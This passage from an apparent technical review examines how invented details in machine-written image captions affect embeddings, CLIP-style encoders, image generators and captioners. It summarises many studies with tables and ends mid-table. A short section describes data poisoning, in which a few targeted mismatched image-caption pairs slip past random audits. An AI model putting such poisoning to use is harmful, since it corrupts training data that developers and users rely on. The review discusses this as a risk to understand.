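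The average rank worsened from 17.05 to 30.91 (p = 0.017), so a single false detail does have a detectable effect on the embedding. But a rank of 31 among 5,000 is still within the top 1%, and someone who looked only at the rank would have no reason to suspect an error. The averages may also depend heavily on a few captions, since one caption that falls by 500 places would account for the whole difference.

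The experiment replaced true details with false ones, so each altered caption also lost a correct detail. Adding an invented man to an otherwise complete caption might have a smaller effect. Kapur and colleagues warn that their measure can't replace hallucination detection, and that an invented detail is most likely to go unnoticed if it happens to help single out the image. They also left out longer descriptions because of CLIP's 77-token limit, so the test doesn't cover captions as long as the ShareGPT4V one.

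### Similarity as a test of truth

Researchers often score generated descriptions by their embedding similarity to a human-written reference. Driggers-Ellis, Tibrewal and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding*, examined how well this works for comics. They had six vision-language models describe 149 comic book pages and used a BERT encoder to compare the descriptions with narrations they had written themselves. They also read the descriptions that five of the models produced for 31 pages and recorded the errors.

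| Model | Cosine similarity | Pages with wrong objects or scenery | Pages with wrong characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.85 | 35% | 45% |
| Idefics3 | 0.85 | 58% | 29% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 0.84 | 77% | 42% |
| CogVLM | 0.84 | 65% | 45% |
| MiniCPM | 0.78 | 100% | 100% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.72 | Not counted | Not counted |

MiniCPM wrote fluent stories unrelated to the pages and still scored 0.78. InstructBLIP mostly repeated the prompt and added one sentence, and scored 0.72. That score is a rough baseline, because a text with almost no information about the page can reach it. MiniCPM's lead over this baseline was nearly half of Qwen2.5's, even though its descriptions were wrong on every page.

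The similarity scores place the two failed models last, but they are much less helpful for comparing the other four, which score within 0.02 of one another although their rates of wrong scenery range from 35% to 77%. A reader who saw only a score of 0.78 also couldn't tell that it meant total failure. Driggers-Ellis and colleagues tested small models on old comics, and nobody outside the team checked the reference narrations, but neither limitation explains how a wholly invented story could score so well.

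*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) found that the cosine similarity between a question and a text answer separated true answers from false ones well on one benchmark but not on another. On 10,000 questions from HaluEval, for which ChatGPT wrote false answers on request, similarity alone gave an AUROC of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance. On TruthfulQA, whose false answers are common misconceptions, the AUROC was 0.365, which means the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones.

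Marín argues that contrastive training groups texts by shared vocabulary and topic, regardless of truth. For example, "Sydney" fits a question about the capital of Australia as well as "Canberra" does. He calls the wrong answer a factual error within the frame and expects embedding geometry to fail to reveal it. Embedding geometry should be better at revealing answers that introduce foreign material, such as invented institutions or mechanisms.

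Marín had one person without expert knowledge answer 212 questions from memory, to get false answers that didn't come from prompting a model. He then counted how often the correct answer was embedded closer to the question than the false one, which would happen half the time by chance. Across four embedders, the rate was 88% to 97% for HaluEval and 69% to 78% for the person's answers. False answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the same questions were about as hard to detect as the person's.

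Detection also depended on the kind of knowledge involved. It was barely better than chance (56.9%) on subjects where answers follow a fixed template, such as programming, but reached 87.8% on subjects that call for explanations of how the world works. For example, the writer explained the database command GROUP BY incorrectly but with the usual vocabulary and sentence structure. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the writer described protein folding, which brought in words from another part of biology. These figures come from one writer and a small sample, so the contrast between the two groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

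Captions are more like the template case. A wrong color or a fork in place of a spoon fits the same sentence and uses the same kind of words, and invented details usually suit the scene. Captioners seldom invent something as out of place as a volcano in the girl's kitchen, which would be easier to catch.

Sinha's (2025) results in *The Semantic Illusion* seem to contradict the high AUROC on HaluEval. Sinha set the detector's threshold to guarantee that it would catch a chosen share of hallucinations. It caught 94% of artificially constructed errors without flagging any correct answers. But on answers that real models had written, embedding-based detectors flagged 100% of the correct answers in HaluEval, 88% in RAGTruth and 50% in WikiBio.

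Marín measured similarity to the question, while Sinha measured similarity to source documents, and the two studies also measure success differently. Suppose a test has 100 correct answers and 100 false ones. Ninety of the false answers are less similar to the source than any correct answer, and the other ten are more similar than all of them. The AUROC is 0.90, but to catch 95 of the false answers, the threshold must be so high that the detector also flags every correct one. Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even when similarity can't separate a small group of plausible errors from correct answers.

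The simple model puts the results on one scale. For one of Marín's embedders, all-mpnet-base-v2, the correct and false answers in HaluEval had an average cosine of 0.10, or w of about 0.9, so the false answers had replaced nearly all the content. For the person's answers, the average was 0.77, or w of about 0.46, and detection fell from 97% to 78%. The man on the couch, with w of about 0.11, is a much smaller change than either. Embeddings can therefore help find captions that describe a different scene altogether, such as those a program attached to the wrong files, but they are a poor way to find one plausible invention in an otherwise accurate caption.

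### Details that similarity hides but a classifier can read

A detail can be present in the vector even if it has little effect on cosine similarity. Lin (2025), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, proves this with a small construction, which we adapt to captions here. One entry of the vector is −0.2 if the text mentions a man and +0.2 if it doesn't, and the other entries represent everything else. We compare an accurate caption of the girl with a paraphrase of it and with a copy that adds the man. The paraphrase differs somewhat in wording, so its other entries have a cosine of 0.9 with those of the original. The copy's other entries are identical to the original's.

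The cosine similarity between the original and the paraphrase is (0.9 + 0.04)/1.04, or 0.90. Between the original and the false copy it is (1 − 0.04)/1.04, or 0.92, so the false copy scores as closer to the original than the paraphrase does. But a classifier that uses only the last entry can identify the captions that mention a man with perfect accuracy.

Lin found a similar gap in real encoders, using 672 AI-written cases about visual experiences, with contrasts such as seeing a pattern and imagining one. When the wrong sentence repeated most of the original's wording, cosine similarities from the embedder MiniLM never favored the correct paraphrase in the contrasts about duration, motion, location or control. Yet simple classifiers trained on the same embeddings identified the right meaning 84% of the time on average across all seven kinds of contrast. They reached 94% with another embedder,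 MPNet, but only 64% with CLIP's text encoder. Lin doesn't treat the difference between the classifiers and cosine similarity as an improvement on the same task, because the sentences came from templates and only the classifiers learned from labeled examples.

Such a classifier detects that a caption mentions a man, but it can't detect whether he is invented. The text embedder never receives the photograph, so its output can't show whether a plausible statement is true. A classifier can still appear to separate true statements from false ones by picking up on style. In Marín's test on TruthfulQA, a classifier trained on the embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.731, which he attributes to the true answers being longer and more cautious than the false ones. Style helps less with captions, because the same captioner writes both the true and the invented details in the same confident style.

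There is probably no single "hallucination direction" that an analyst could subtract from every vector. In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) compared a captioner's internal activations for faithful and altered captions of the same images. They sorted the differences into several clusters, reasoning that invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations point in partly different directions. A separate text embedder has even less information than the captioner, because it receives only the caption and not the image.

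A model trained on caption embeddings can learn as easily from a man who appears only in the caption as from one who is in the image, even when every similarity score between the captions and their images looks normal.

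## Training image-text encoders on generated captions

When a CLIP-style encoder is trained on generated captions, invented details are treated as correct descriptions of their images. The harm depends on how these errors are distributed across the training set. The formula for the loss, the number that training minimizes, shows why.

### The loss with a false caption in it

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CLIPS*, write out the standard version. A batch has N images x₁ … x_N with captions y₁ … y_N. The image encoder f and the text encoder g turn them into vectors, and "sim" is usually cosine similarity. The loss for image i is

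Lᵢ = −log [ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), g(yᵢ))/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sim(f(xᵢ), g(yⱼ))/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every caption in the batch. The expression in brackets is the probability the model gives to the image's own caption. The temperature τ, which often starts at 0.07, controls how much small differences in similarity count. The full loss averages Lᵢ over all images, does the same in the other direction (from each caption to the images), and takes the mean of the two.

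Suppose the girl's photograph has a similarity of 0.30 with an accurate caption and 0.10 with the captions of the freight train and the flower. At τ = 0.07, the probability of her own caption is 0.897 and the loss is 0.109. If adding the man to her caption lowers the similarity to 0.28, the probability falls to 0.867 and the loss rises to 0.142. Training can reduce the loss by moving her photograph's embedding toward text about men, which makes the embedding of a photograph without a man more like that of one with a man. It can also change the text encoder so that mentions of men affect a caption's embedding less, but the encoder then becomes less sensitive to a detail that is true of other images.

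Differentiating the loss gives the direction in which it pushes the image's vector, apart from a constant factor:

g(yᵢ) − Σⱼ pᵢⱼ g(yⱼ),

where pᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to caption j for image i. The image moves toward its own caption and away from a weighted average of all the captions in the batch. In the simple model of a caption's vector, the man has weight w. If no other caption in the batch mentions a man, the photograph moves toward "man" with a strength of w(1 − pᵢᵢ). If every caption mentions him with the same weight, the two terms cancel in his direction and he has no effect. An invention therefore does most harm when the captioner adds it to some kinds of image and not to others, as captioners tend to do.

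### Scattered and repeated errors

With hundreds of millions of pairs, an encoder mostly learns what the captions of similar images have in common. Suppose 100 photographs of kitchens without men each have a caption with one invented detail, which has weight w in the caption's embedding. If the details are 100 unrelated objects, the average embedding has a weight of only w/100 toward each object, and the invented parts of that average have a combined length of w/10. If all 100 captions add a man, the average has the full weight w toward "man". Scattered errors average out only partly, because each takes up space in its caption that true content could have filled.

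The effect of a repeated error also depends on how much its rate differs between scenes. In theory, with enough data and flexible enough encoders, the loss is lowest when the similarity divided by τ equals a constant plus the logarithm of a ratio: how often a caption accompanies an image, divided by how often it would by chance. Suppose we consider only whether a caption mentions a man. As in the earlier example, the captioner mentions a man in 8% of captions for kitchens without one and 1% of captions for gardens without one, and it always mentions a man who is present.

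On this logarithmic scale, photographs with men score ln(1/0.01), or 4.61, higher than gardens without men, and kitchens without men score ln(0.08/0.01), or 2.08, higher than those gardens. The kitchens are therefore 45% of the way from a garden without a man to a photograph with one, although 92% of their captions correctly mention no man. If the captioner added men to 1% of both kinds of scene, kitchens and gardens would score the same. Real encoders don't reach this optimum, so the calculation indicates the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

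Using several captioners should help where their errors differ. In *PolyGen*, Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with images, training encoders on pictures from four image generators so that any one generator's quirks would be a less reliable cue. With the same number of training images, their method scored 19% higher on a combined measure than SynthCLIP, which uses one generator. However, they also trained on deliberately altered captions, so the extra generators may not account for the whole gain. The benefit of using several captioners should also be smaller when they share a language prior, since they make some of the same errors.

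### Rescuing images with poor alt-text

Generated captions became popular despite their errors because alt-text is often worse. Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues, in *Improving multimodal datasets with image captioning* (2023), give examples of web text such as "Italien - Ligurien", which names a region of Italy, and "Image Not Found". The usual remedy was to keep only the image-text pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as most similar, which discarded many good images along with their bad text. Nguyen and colleagues kept the images and used the captioner BLIP2 to write new captions.

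They trained encoders on a pool of 128 million web images and tested them on ImageNet by zero-shot classification. In this test, the encoder, with no further training, compares a photograph with a short text for each of 1,000 categories, such as "a photo of a dog", and selects the closest text.

| Training text | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web text, all images | 17.6% |
| Web text, best-matching 30% of pairs | 27.3% |
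| BLIP2 captions, all images | 28.1% |
| Best-matching 30% with web text, plus BLIP2 captions for other images if they match well enough | 31.7% |

The similarity filter in the last row removes captions that describe the wrong thing altogether. It is much less useful against an invented object such as a fork, since CLIP rarely ranked the true caption first in Liu and colleagues' tests with added objects.

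Nguyen and colleagues attribute the results to differences in noise and diversity. BLIP2's captions matched their images better on average than web text did (a cosine similarity of 0.251 versus 0.208), but they contained fewer distinct three-word sequences. Combining the two sources kept the noise low and restored some of the diversity.

They also compared an encoder trained only on web text with one trained only on BLIP2 captions, each using the best-matching 30% of its pairs. The two had almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but the caption-trained encoder did better on 23 of 38 tasks, with large gains in reading digits and in retrieval (finding the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption). It scored 9.7 points lower on car models, 8.9 lower on dishes and 4.9 lower on pet breeds. Web text often includes such names, while a captioner tends to write "a car" or "a dog". But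 the largest loss, 11 points, was on a test of everyday objects, so missing names can't be the whole explanation.

The advantage on ImageNet also shrank as the data grew. Adding BLIP2 captions to the best selection of web text raised accuracy by 2.5 points with a pool of 400 million pairs, but by only 1.2 points with 1.28 billion. The retrieval gains remained large. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that image selection matters more at the larger scale, and that generated captions become more repetitive as their number grows, so each additional caption improves the encoder less.

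### Short captions, long captions and mixtures

In *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models*, Lai, Saveris and colleagues at Apple (2024) tested how far generated captions can replace alt-text. They first trained a captioner on captions written by people, partly to reduce hallucination, then used it to write short captions of 10 to 15 tokens and descriptive ones of 40 to 60 tokens for 300 million web images. The retrieval columns below give the share of searches in which the correct match came first. For the last column, they used linear probing, which trains a simple classifier on the finished image embeddings.

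| Training text | COCO, find the text | COCO, find the image | ImageNet, zero-shot | ImageNet, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 54.2% | 37.0% | 65.7% | 78.3% |
| Short captions | 57.0% | 35.2% | 49.1% | Unclear |
| Descriptive captions | 52.3% | 29.0% | 27.3% | 75.7% |
| Short captions and alt-text | 66.7% | 48.1% | 66.6% | 79.9% |
| Descriptive captions and alt-text | 65.8% | 46.1% | 66.2% | 80.0% |
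| All generated types and alt-text | 70.1% | 50.2% | 64.9% | 79.6% |

The paper's linear-probe row for short captions repeats the numbers for short captions with alt-text, which looks like a copying error.

Compared with alt-text, short captions alone improved text retrieval but slightly worsened image retrieval, and they cut zero-shot accuracy by 16.6 points. Descriptive captions alone did worse than alt-text on every measure. Mixing either type with alt-text gave much better retrieval than any single source and preserved zero-shot accuracy. The best balance was about 40% to 50% alt-text. Using a model to merge the alt-text into each generated caption worked less well than simply mixing the two.

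The comparison does not show whether hallucination caused the descriptive captions' poor results. These captions contained 8.1 separate assertions on average, against 2.5 in the short ones, so each had more chances to include an error. But they also differed in length and style, which could also have affected the results.

The linear probe gives some evidence against invention as the main cause. The encoder trained on descriptive captions trailed the one trained on alt-text by 38.4 points zero-shot, but by only 2.6 with a trained classifier. The image encoder had evidently learned most of the visual differences between categories, and the main difficulty was matching its embeddings to short category names. Lai and colleagues suggest that training on long descriptions leaves an encoder poorly prepared for short texts like "a photo of a dog". But a classifier can learn to ignore a false "man"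 component in the embeddings, so the probe doesn't rule out invention.

Li, Tu and colleagues tested mixtures of generated captions and original web text on a larger collection, Recap-DataComp-1B, in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (2025). Mixing the two improved performance by an average of 3.1% across four retrieval tasks. In the 2024 version of the paper, GPT-4V rated the generated captions above the web text, at 4.14 against 3.71. However, the audit by Zhang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the details in this dataset's generated captions were invented. Captions with many false details can therefore still improve retrieval when the original web text is poor and some of it is kept in the mixture.

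In their CLIPS experiments, Liu and colleagues varied caption length by shortening generated captions from 128 tokens to 64, 32 and 16, without writing new ones. They trained encoders of three sizes on the generated captions together with the original web text. To shorten a caption, they tried keeping its beginning, a continuous block from a random position, random words, or randomly chosen sentences. Shorter pieces generally gave better retrieval at every model size. The best length was 32 tokens, or about one or two sentences, and the final method uses one random sentence per caption.

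This gain probably didn't come from removing invented details. If training picks one sentence at random from the long caption of the girl, it leaves out the man eight times in nine. When it does pick the sentence about him, that sentence makes up most of the text, so his average influence stays at about one-ninth, as in the full caption. Keeping only the beginning of the caption would have removed him every time, and first sentences tend to contain the fewest errors. Yet this method improved retrieval less than picking random sentences or blocks did. Showing the encoder different parts of a caption seems to have mattered more than showing it the most accurate part.

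### Rewritten ultrasound captions and missing hashtags

Two studies from 2026 tested other changes to the text. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ultrasound Vision-Language Alignment via Contrastive Learning*, trained encoders on 16,464 ultrasound images of the breast, liver, lung and thyroid. Experts wrote the text for most of them. For the other 22%, a program filled in templates from the recorded data, producing captions such as "An ultrasound image of breast with benign findings." In a second version, a language model rewrote each template caption in more natural prose.

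In the captions Lyu and colleagues analyzed, rewriting templates with a language model raised the number of distinct words from 302 to 729 and the average length from 12.7 to 19.2 words. The rewritten captions did not consistently improve zero-shot classification, and they lowered accuracy for the stronger CLIP-based models. The language model had no access to the images and was instructed to use every recorded field and invent nothing. If it followed those instructions, both versions contained the same facts, so the experiment tests the effect of wording, not hallucination. Lyu and colleagues suggest that templates work well partly because they resemble the short labels used in the test.

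Templates can also contain unsupported statements. When a record had no entry for findings, the program inserted "unremarkable findings" by default, which reports missing data as a medical observation. This error is repeated across captions, so it doesn't average out. Even a malignant tumor could get a caption that calls the findings unremarkable.

The study also shows that high similarity between images and their captions is a poor sign of a useful encoder. Training both encoders fully in a CLIP-based model raised the average similarity of matching pairs to 0.534, but accuracy on the internal test was only 9.1%. Training only the small layers after the encoders gave a similarity of 0.323 and an accuracy of 33.6%.

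*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes encoders that Meta trained on billions of images and videos from Facebook and Instagram. For videos, generated captions improved retrieval by 6% compared with users' own captions. But training on generated captions alone lowered performance by 4% on Kinetics, a test of action recognition.

The paper gives two explanations. One is repetitive phrasing, which affected about 3% of the video captions. The other is the absence of hashtags, which often name the action. To test a remedy, the team used one training loss on the generated captions and another on the hashtags, weighted equally. This restored performance on Kinetics and kept the retrieval gains. The generated captions, including any hallucinated details, were still in the training data, so the result favors missing information over hallucination as the cause of the drop.

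Mishra and colleagues also report that less than 1% of captions had hallucinations, repeated phrases or excessive length. This seems to conflict with their own figure of 3% for repetition. It is also far below the rates in other audits, so it probably counts only conspicuous failures. Using a language model to rewrite the captions and fix these problems improved retrieval by another 4%. Rewriting can remove repetition and wordiness, but a model that has only the text can't tell whether a man mentioned in a caption was in the video.

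### Captions as fixed targets

*Omni-Embed-Mini* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2026), a system for searching images, video, audio and documents, relies on generated captions even more directly. It starts with a text embedder and leaves it unchanged. One captioner writes a dense description of each item, the embedder turns the description into a vector, and training moves the item's own embedding toward that vector.

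The training combines a contrastive loss with a second term, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between an item's embedding and its caption's embedding. The second term doesn't compare the item with mismatched captions, so an invented detail that appears in every caption doesn't cancel out as it does in the contrastive loss. If the captioner added a man to every caption, this term would move every image's embedding toward "man".

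On average, training on the dense captions scored 7.0 points higher than training on the datasets' original captions. The gain was 8.6 points for images and 14.1 for video, where a short caption leaves out most events. Kurpath and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the captions could still distort the embeddings, and they describe four features that limit the damage:

- The captioner's prompt includes the original caption where one exists, which gives it an accurate starting point. It can still contradict or embellish this text. In one printed example, "a conveyor belt" becomes "a descending escalator", which may be a correction or an error.
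- The target is one vector for the whole caption, so a single wrong word has less influence than it would if the model had to reproduce the text. A repeated error still shifts many targets the same way.
- When training looks for difficult mismatches, it discards candidates with a cosine above 0.92. This prevents it from pushing apart items that really match, but it doesn't check the caption that serves as the target.
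- The text embedder never changes, so bad captions can't affect searches that involve only text. They can still affect searches for images.

The paper acknowledges that the study did not filter captions for factual accuracy or test how search quality falls as captions get worse. It also notes that errors from a single captioner affect the whole collection in the same way and don't average out. It proposes checking captions against a second captioner, filtering them with an independent model, and having people verify samples.

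### Which explanation fits the losses

None of these training experiments isolates hallucination. Nguyen, Lai, Li, Kurpath and their colleagues changed the source of the text, which changes its accuracy, vocabulary, length and level of detail together. The CLIPS experiments changed how much of each caption the encoder received, the ultrasound study changed the wording, and the remedy at Meta restored missing information. Zhang and colleagues' captioner raised the share of captions without hallucination from 48.3% to 77.9%, but they also aimed to make the captions richer in knowledge. Liu and colleagues trained an encoder with captions known to be false, but only as wrong answers for it to reject.

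The loss of names and rare concepts is the best-supported explanation for the drop in classification performance. Lai and colleagues counted more distinct named things in alt-text than in the generated captions, and adding alt-text or hashtags back largely removed the losses. The CLIPS experiments also give good support for text length as an explanation, at least for retrieval.

The effect of repetitive style is harder to isolate. Nguyen and colleagues compared BLIP2 with a version further trained on COCO captions. The second version used 28% fewer distinct three-word sequences. Encoders trained on its captions scored 22.7% on ImageNet, compared with 28.1% for those trained on the original BLIP2's captions, but did better on a retrieval test. Less variety may have caused the ImageNet drop, but training on COCO also teaches a captioner to describe everyday scenes in general terms, so the captions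 may have lost specific names too.

The effect of invented caption details on the encoder remains unknown, and the usual tests would probably miss it. The embedding of a kitchen photograph can shift somewhat toward "man" and still be closest to its own caption or to the right ImageNet category. A better test would use the encoder to search for photographs of men and count how often kitchens without men rank above gardens without men. To isolate the cause, researchers could start with accurate captions and replace a known share of the details with false ones of the same length and style. Comparing scattered replacements with repeated ones would then show how well the averaging argument holds in practice.

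### Deliberately wrong captions

A captioner tends to repeat the same kinds of accidental error, so a random sample of its captions gives a fair idea of the common ones. Someone who deliberately tampers with training data, which is called data poisoning, can choose where the errors go. Research has found that a very small number of deliberately mismatched image-caption pairs can make a contrastive encoder associate a chosen target with the wrong concept. The encoder's ordinary test scores may hardly change.

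An average error rate therefore doesn't limit this risk. One hundred targeted pairs among 100 million make up 0.0001% of a dataset, and a random audit of 1,000 captions would have about a 0.1% chance of including one. A dataset with a 4% hallucination rate could be more dangerous than one with a 25% rate if someone had tampered with the first.

Accidental errors can occasionally be just as concentrated. If a captioner gives one rare bird the wrong name every time, the mistake barely affects the overall error rate, but it appears in every generated caption from which the encoder could learn the bird's name.

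## Training image generators and captioners on generated captions

Image generators and captioners also learn from pairs of images and captions. A generator learns which images go with a caption, while a captioner learns which captions go with an image, so the same invented detail affects them differently.

### What each model learns from a false detail

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to an image, and the model tries to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, write the quantity that training minimizes, averaged over the training set, as

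‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, τ(c))‖²,

where ε is the noise, ε_θ is the model's prediction, zₜ is the noisy image at step t, and τ(c) is the embedding of the caption c. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a prompt. As in contrastive training, no step checks whether a caption is true.

Suppose a captioner describes 1,000 photographs of kitchens, 100 of which contain a fork. It mentions a fork in all 100 of those captions and in 10% of the other 900, so 190 captions mention one. A generator that learned these pairs perfectly would draw a fork for only 100/190, or 53%, of kitchen prompts that mention one. A captioner that learned them perfectly would repeat the error, adding a fork to its captions for 10% of kitchens without one. If the training captions left out half of the real forks, the generator would also sometimes draw a fork when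 the prompt didn't mention one.

### Short true captions and long altered ones

Builders of image generators adopted generated captions in 2023. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reported improvements across the board from training on them, and Yu and colleagues credit OpenAI's DALL-E 3 with making long captions common practice. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with more than 300 controlled experiments, also found that long captions produce stronger generators than short ones. Generators trained on long captions did worse on short prompts, but expanding the prompts with a language model reduced this problem.

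Zeng and colleagues also cropped each image to a square before captioning it. A caption of the full photograph could have correctly mentioned a man at the edge, but if the crop then removed him, the caption would have been false for the image that the generator received.

Cheng and colleagues varied the accuracy and detail of captions separately. They used 8,012 images for which people had described both the whole scene and individual regions. A language model shortened each description to at most 77 tokens and wrote a false version by changing its structure, editing its content or shuffling its words. The researchers varied the share of descriptions left unaltered and the number of regional descriptions added to the main caption. They fine-tuned the image generator PixArt-α on each of the 20 combinations and tested how well its images matched prompts about colors, shapes, textures, positions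 and interactions. The table gives the average score on the five tasks (higher is better).

| Unaltered descriptions | None added | One added | Two added | Three added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2377 | 0.2701 | 0.2814 | 0.3000 |
| 25% | 0.2565 | 0.2834 | 0.2927 | 0.3138 |
| 50% | 0.2826 | 0.3137 | 0.3167 | 0.3237 |
| 75% | 0.2987 | 0.3251 | 0.3281 | 0.3361 |
| 100% | 0.3196 | 0.3379 | 0.3408 | 0.3471 |

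Short true captions scored higher (0.3196) than long captions in which every description was false (0.3000), although the long ones had nearly three times as many nouns. But added detail raised the score at every level of accuracy. Three extra descriptions helped most when every description was false, raising the score by 0.062, compared with 0.028 when every description was true.

A whole sentence counts as altered even if only one detail in it was changed, which helps explain these results. Cheng and colleagues note that such a sentence is typically still mostly accurate. If someone changed the human caption of the girl to "A man is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk", the table, the sandwiches and the milk would still be right. The captions in the 0% row therefore contain many true details, and longer captions contain more of them, so the row's caption precision (the share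 of statements that are true) is above 0%.

The long captions averaged 35.2 nouns and the short ones 12.3, so the long captions mentioned more things that were actually in the image unless about 65% of their nouns were wrong. Yet they produced a worse generator. False details therefore seem to do harm beyond taking up space that true details could have filled.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall. Their table supports this at its extremes, but less clearly at the error rates of real captioners. The HalDec-Bench captioners listed earlier made an error in 6.5% to 26.6% of their sentences, which is closest to the table's rows for 75% and 100% unaltered text. Starting from short captions with 75% unaltered text, correcting the rest would raise the score by 0.021, while adding one regional description of the same quality would raise it by 0.026. Long captions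 with half their descriptions altered (0.3237) also scored higher than short captions with none altered.

The balance also depends on the task. For color, the short true captions scored 0.344 and the long altered ones 0.287. For spatial relations, such as left and right, the long altered captions scored higher, at 0.173 compared with 0.151. Shuffling the words of a sentence can keep every object but pair it with the wrong color, which may explain why color was affected most.

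The paper gives no margins of error, so the smaller differences in the table could be noise. The alterations also differ from a captioner's mistakes. They replace true details, which lowers recall as well as precision, and there is no obvious reason they would add the same object to thousands of similar scenes, as a captioner might.

In a second experiment, Cheng and colleagues used generated captions for 118,000 COCO images. BLIP2's captions mentioned an average of 2.1 things with an estimated accuracy of 93%, while those from a small captioner called uform mentioned 6.5 with an accuracy of 83%. Generators trained on BLIP2's captions scored higher than those trained on uform's, but only by 0.006 with one generator and 0.010 with another. LLaVA's captions mentioned 4.9 things with 91% accuracy and gave the best results with both generators. The accuracy was estimated using a LLaVA model,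 which could have favored LLaVA's captions, and the three captioners differ in style as well as accuracy.

### Giving doubtful words less weight

Yu and colleagues tried to make an image generator less sensitive to invented details without correcting the captions. They describe their paper as work in progress, and it still gives the number of captions in the dataset as the placeholder "XXX". A third captioner, a weaker one meant for comparison, is named only as "XX" and doesn't appear in the results.

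The method uses a vision-language model to give each caption token three scores: its probability with the image, its probability from the text alone, and the second minus the first. In the earlier example, the fork's scores are 0.45, 0.60 and +0.15, and the napkin's are 0.40, 0.10 and −0.30. GPT-4o marked the invented words in 1,000 captions, and the scores of those words had a somewhat different distribution from the scores of all tokens, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

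For training, the researchers used the text-only score. They adjusted the generator's attention to tokens that score above a threshold, on the theory that a word predictable from text alone is more likely to be invented. But many predictable words are true, such as "table" after "a girl is sitting at a". The best threshold was the 30th percentile of the scores. As the paper describes it, this would affect about 70% of tokens, although only 17% to 20% of the objects in these captions were invented. The printed formula also gives the affected tokens negative weights, so the exact procedure is unclear.

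Stable Diffusion 2.1 was fine-tuned on 400,000 images with three sets of captions. GPT-4o then judged whether the generated images matched 800 prompts about positions, colors, numbers and features. In the table, FID measures how much the generated images as a group differ from real ones, and lower is better. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that uses the generator's internal features to sort small pictures into ten categories.

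| Training captions | Prompts followed | FID | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 36.5% | 26.4 | 82.2% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 38.8% | 27.3 | 85.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6, reweighted | 40.3% | 31.5 | 92.5% |
| Share-Captioner | 41.5% | 27.1 | 89.5% |
| Share-Captioner, reweighted | 43.0% | 24.6 | 94.7% |

For each captioner, reweighting added only 1.5 points to the share of prompts that the image generator followed. With 800 prompts, the margin of error on each score is about 3.4 points, so the gain could be due to chance. For LLaVA's captions, the average also combines large changes in both directions. Accuracy on color rose from 44% to 56%, but accuracy on number fell from 21% to 12%. FID also got worse. The gains on the linear probe, 7.5 and 5.2 points, are larger and more consistent.

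Yu and colleagues also tried deleting the suspect tokens. The resulting generator followed 37.8% of prompts, compared with 43.0% for the reweighted one. According to the table for this comparison, all the models used LLaVA's captions, but the 43.0% row is identical to the Share-Captioner results. Deletion might have lowered the score by one point or by nearly four, depending on which captions the researchers used.

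The results for the unmodified captioners are evidence against using hallucination rate to predict how useful captions are for training. Share-Captioner invented a slightly higher proportion of the objects it mentioned than LLaVA did, but its captions produced a better image generator on every measure in the table. They were also about 30% longer. This fits Cheng and colleagues' results, in which more detail could outweigh a moderate increase in errors.

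### Does a captioner inherit or amplify invention?

Hirota and colleagues tested how errors in captions pass to a captioner trained on them. They fine-tuned the pretrained model BLIP separately on each of the four caption sets compared earlier, then had each resulting model describe COCO validation images. They report in their abstract that training on enriched captions increases hallucination by 59.5%.

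That figure matches the average relative rise in CHAIRᵢ, the share of mentioned objects that are invented, for the three generated sets. CHAIRᵢ rose from 2.2% to 4.4% for CapsFusion (a 100% increase), from 4.0% to 6.3% for FuseCap (57.5%) and from 5.7% to 6.9% for ShareGPT4V (21%). The average gives most weight to the set that started with the fewest errors. It also excludes the model trained on human captions, because a percentage rise from zero is undefined.

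The table gives CHAIRₛ, the share of captions with at least one invented object, for all four models. For the last column, we assume that a model copies every invention in its training captions and independently adds its own at a rate of 4.7%, the rate of the model trained on human captions. For FuseCap, this gives 1 − (1 − 0.092)(1 − 0.047), or 13.5%.

| Training captions | In the training captions | In the model's captions | Rise in points | Expected in the model's captions |
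|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 0% | 4.7% | 4.7 | 4.7% |
| CapsFusion | 3.5% | 7.2% | 3.7 | 8.0% |
| FuseCap | 9.2% | 13.2% | 4.0 | 13.5% |
| ShareGPT4V | 20.7% | 21.5% | 0.8 | 24.4% |

The results support the idea that models inherit hallucination from their training captions. The four models rank in the same order for hallucination as the captions they were trained on, and the model trained on ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the image in more than a fifth of the captions it wrote. Its captions averaged 154 tokens, compared with 11 for the model trained on human captions, so length accounts for part of the gap between the two. But its CHAIRᵢ, which doesn't automatically rise with length, was also more than twice as high (6.9% compared with 3.1%).

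The results don't support the idea that enriched captions amplify hallucination. Hallucination rose most with human captions, and no model hallucinated more than we would expect from copying plus BLIP's ordinary errors. But the human captions score zero by definition, so if they contain any errors, the 4.7-point rise is an overestimate.

Hirota and colleagues report that gender bias is amplified by 30.9% on average, but this doesn't match the average relative change in any of their three measures. Gender error is the share of captions that call a woman a man or the reverse. LIC measures how much more gender-stereotyped information captions contain than human-written ones, so human captions score zero by definition. Recall disparity is the average difference between how often captions mention an object in photographs of men and in photographs of women. Each cell gives the training captions'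 score, then the trained model's.

| Training captions | Gender error | LIC | Recall disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 |
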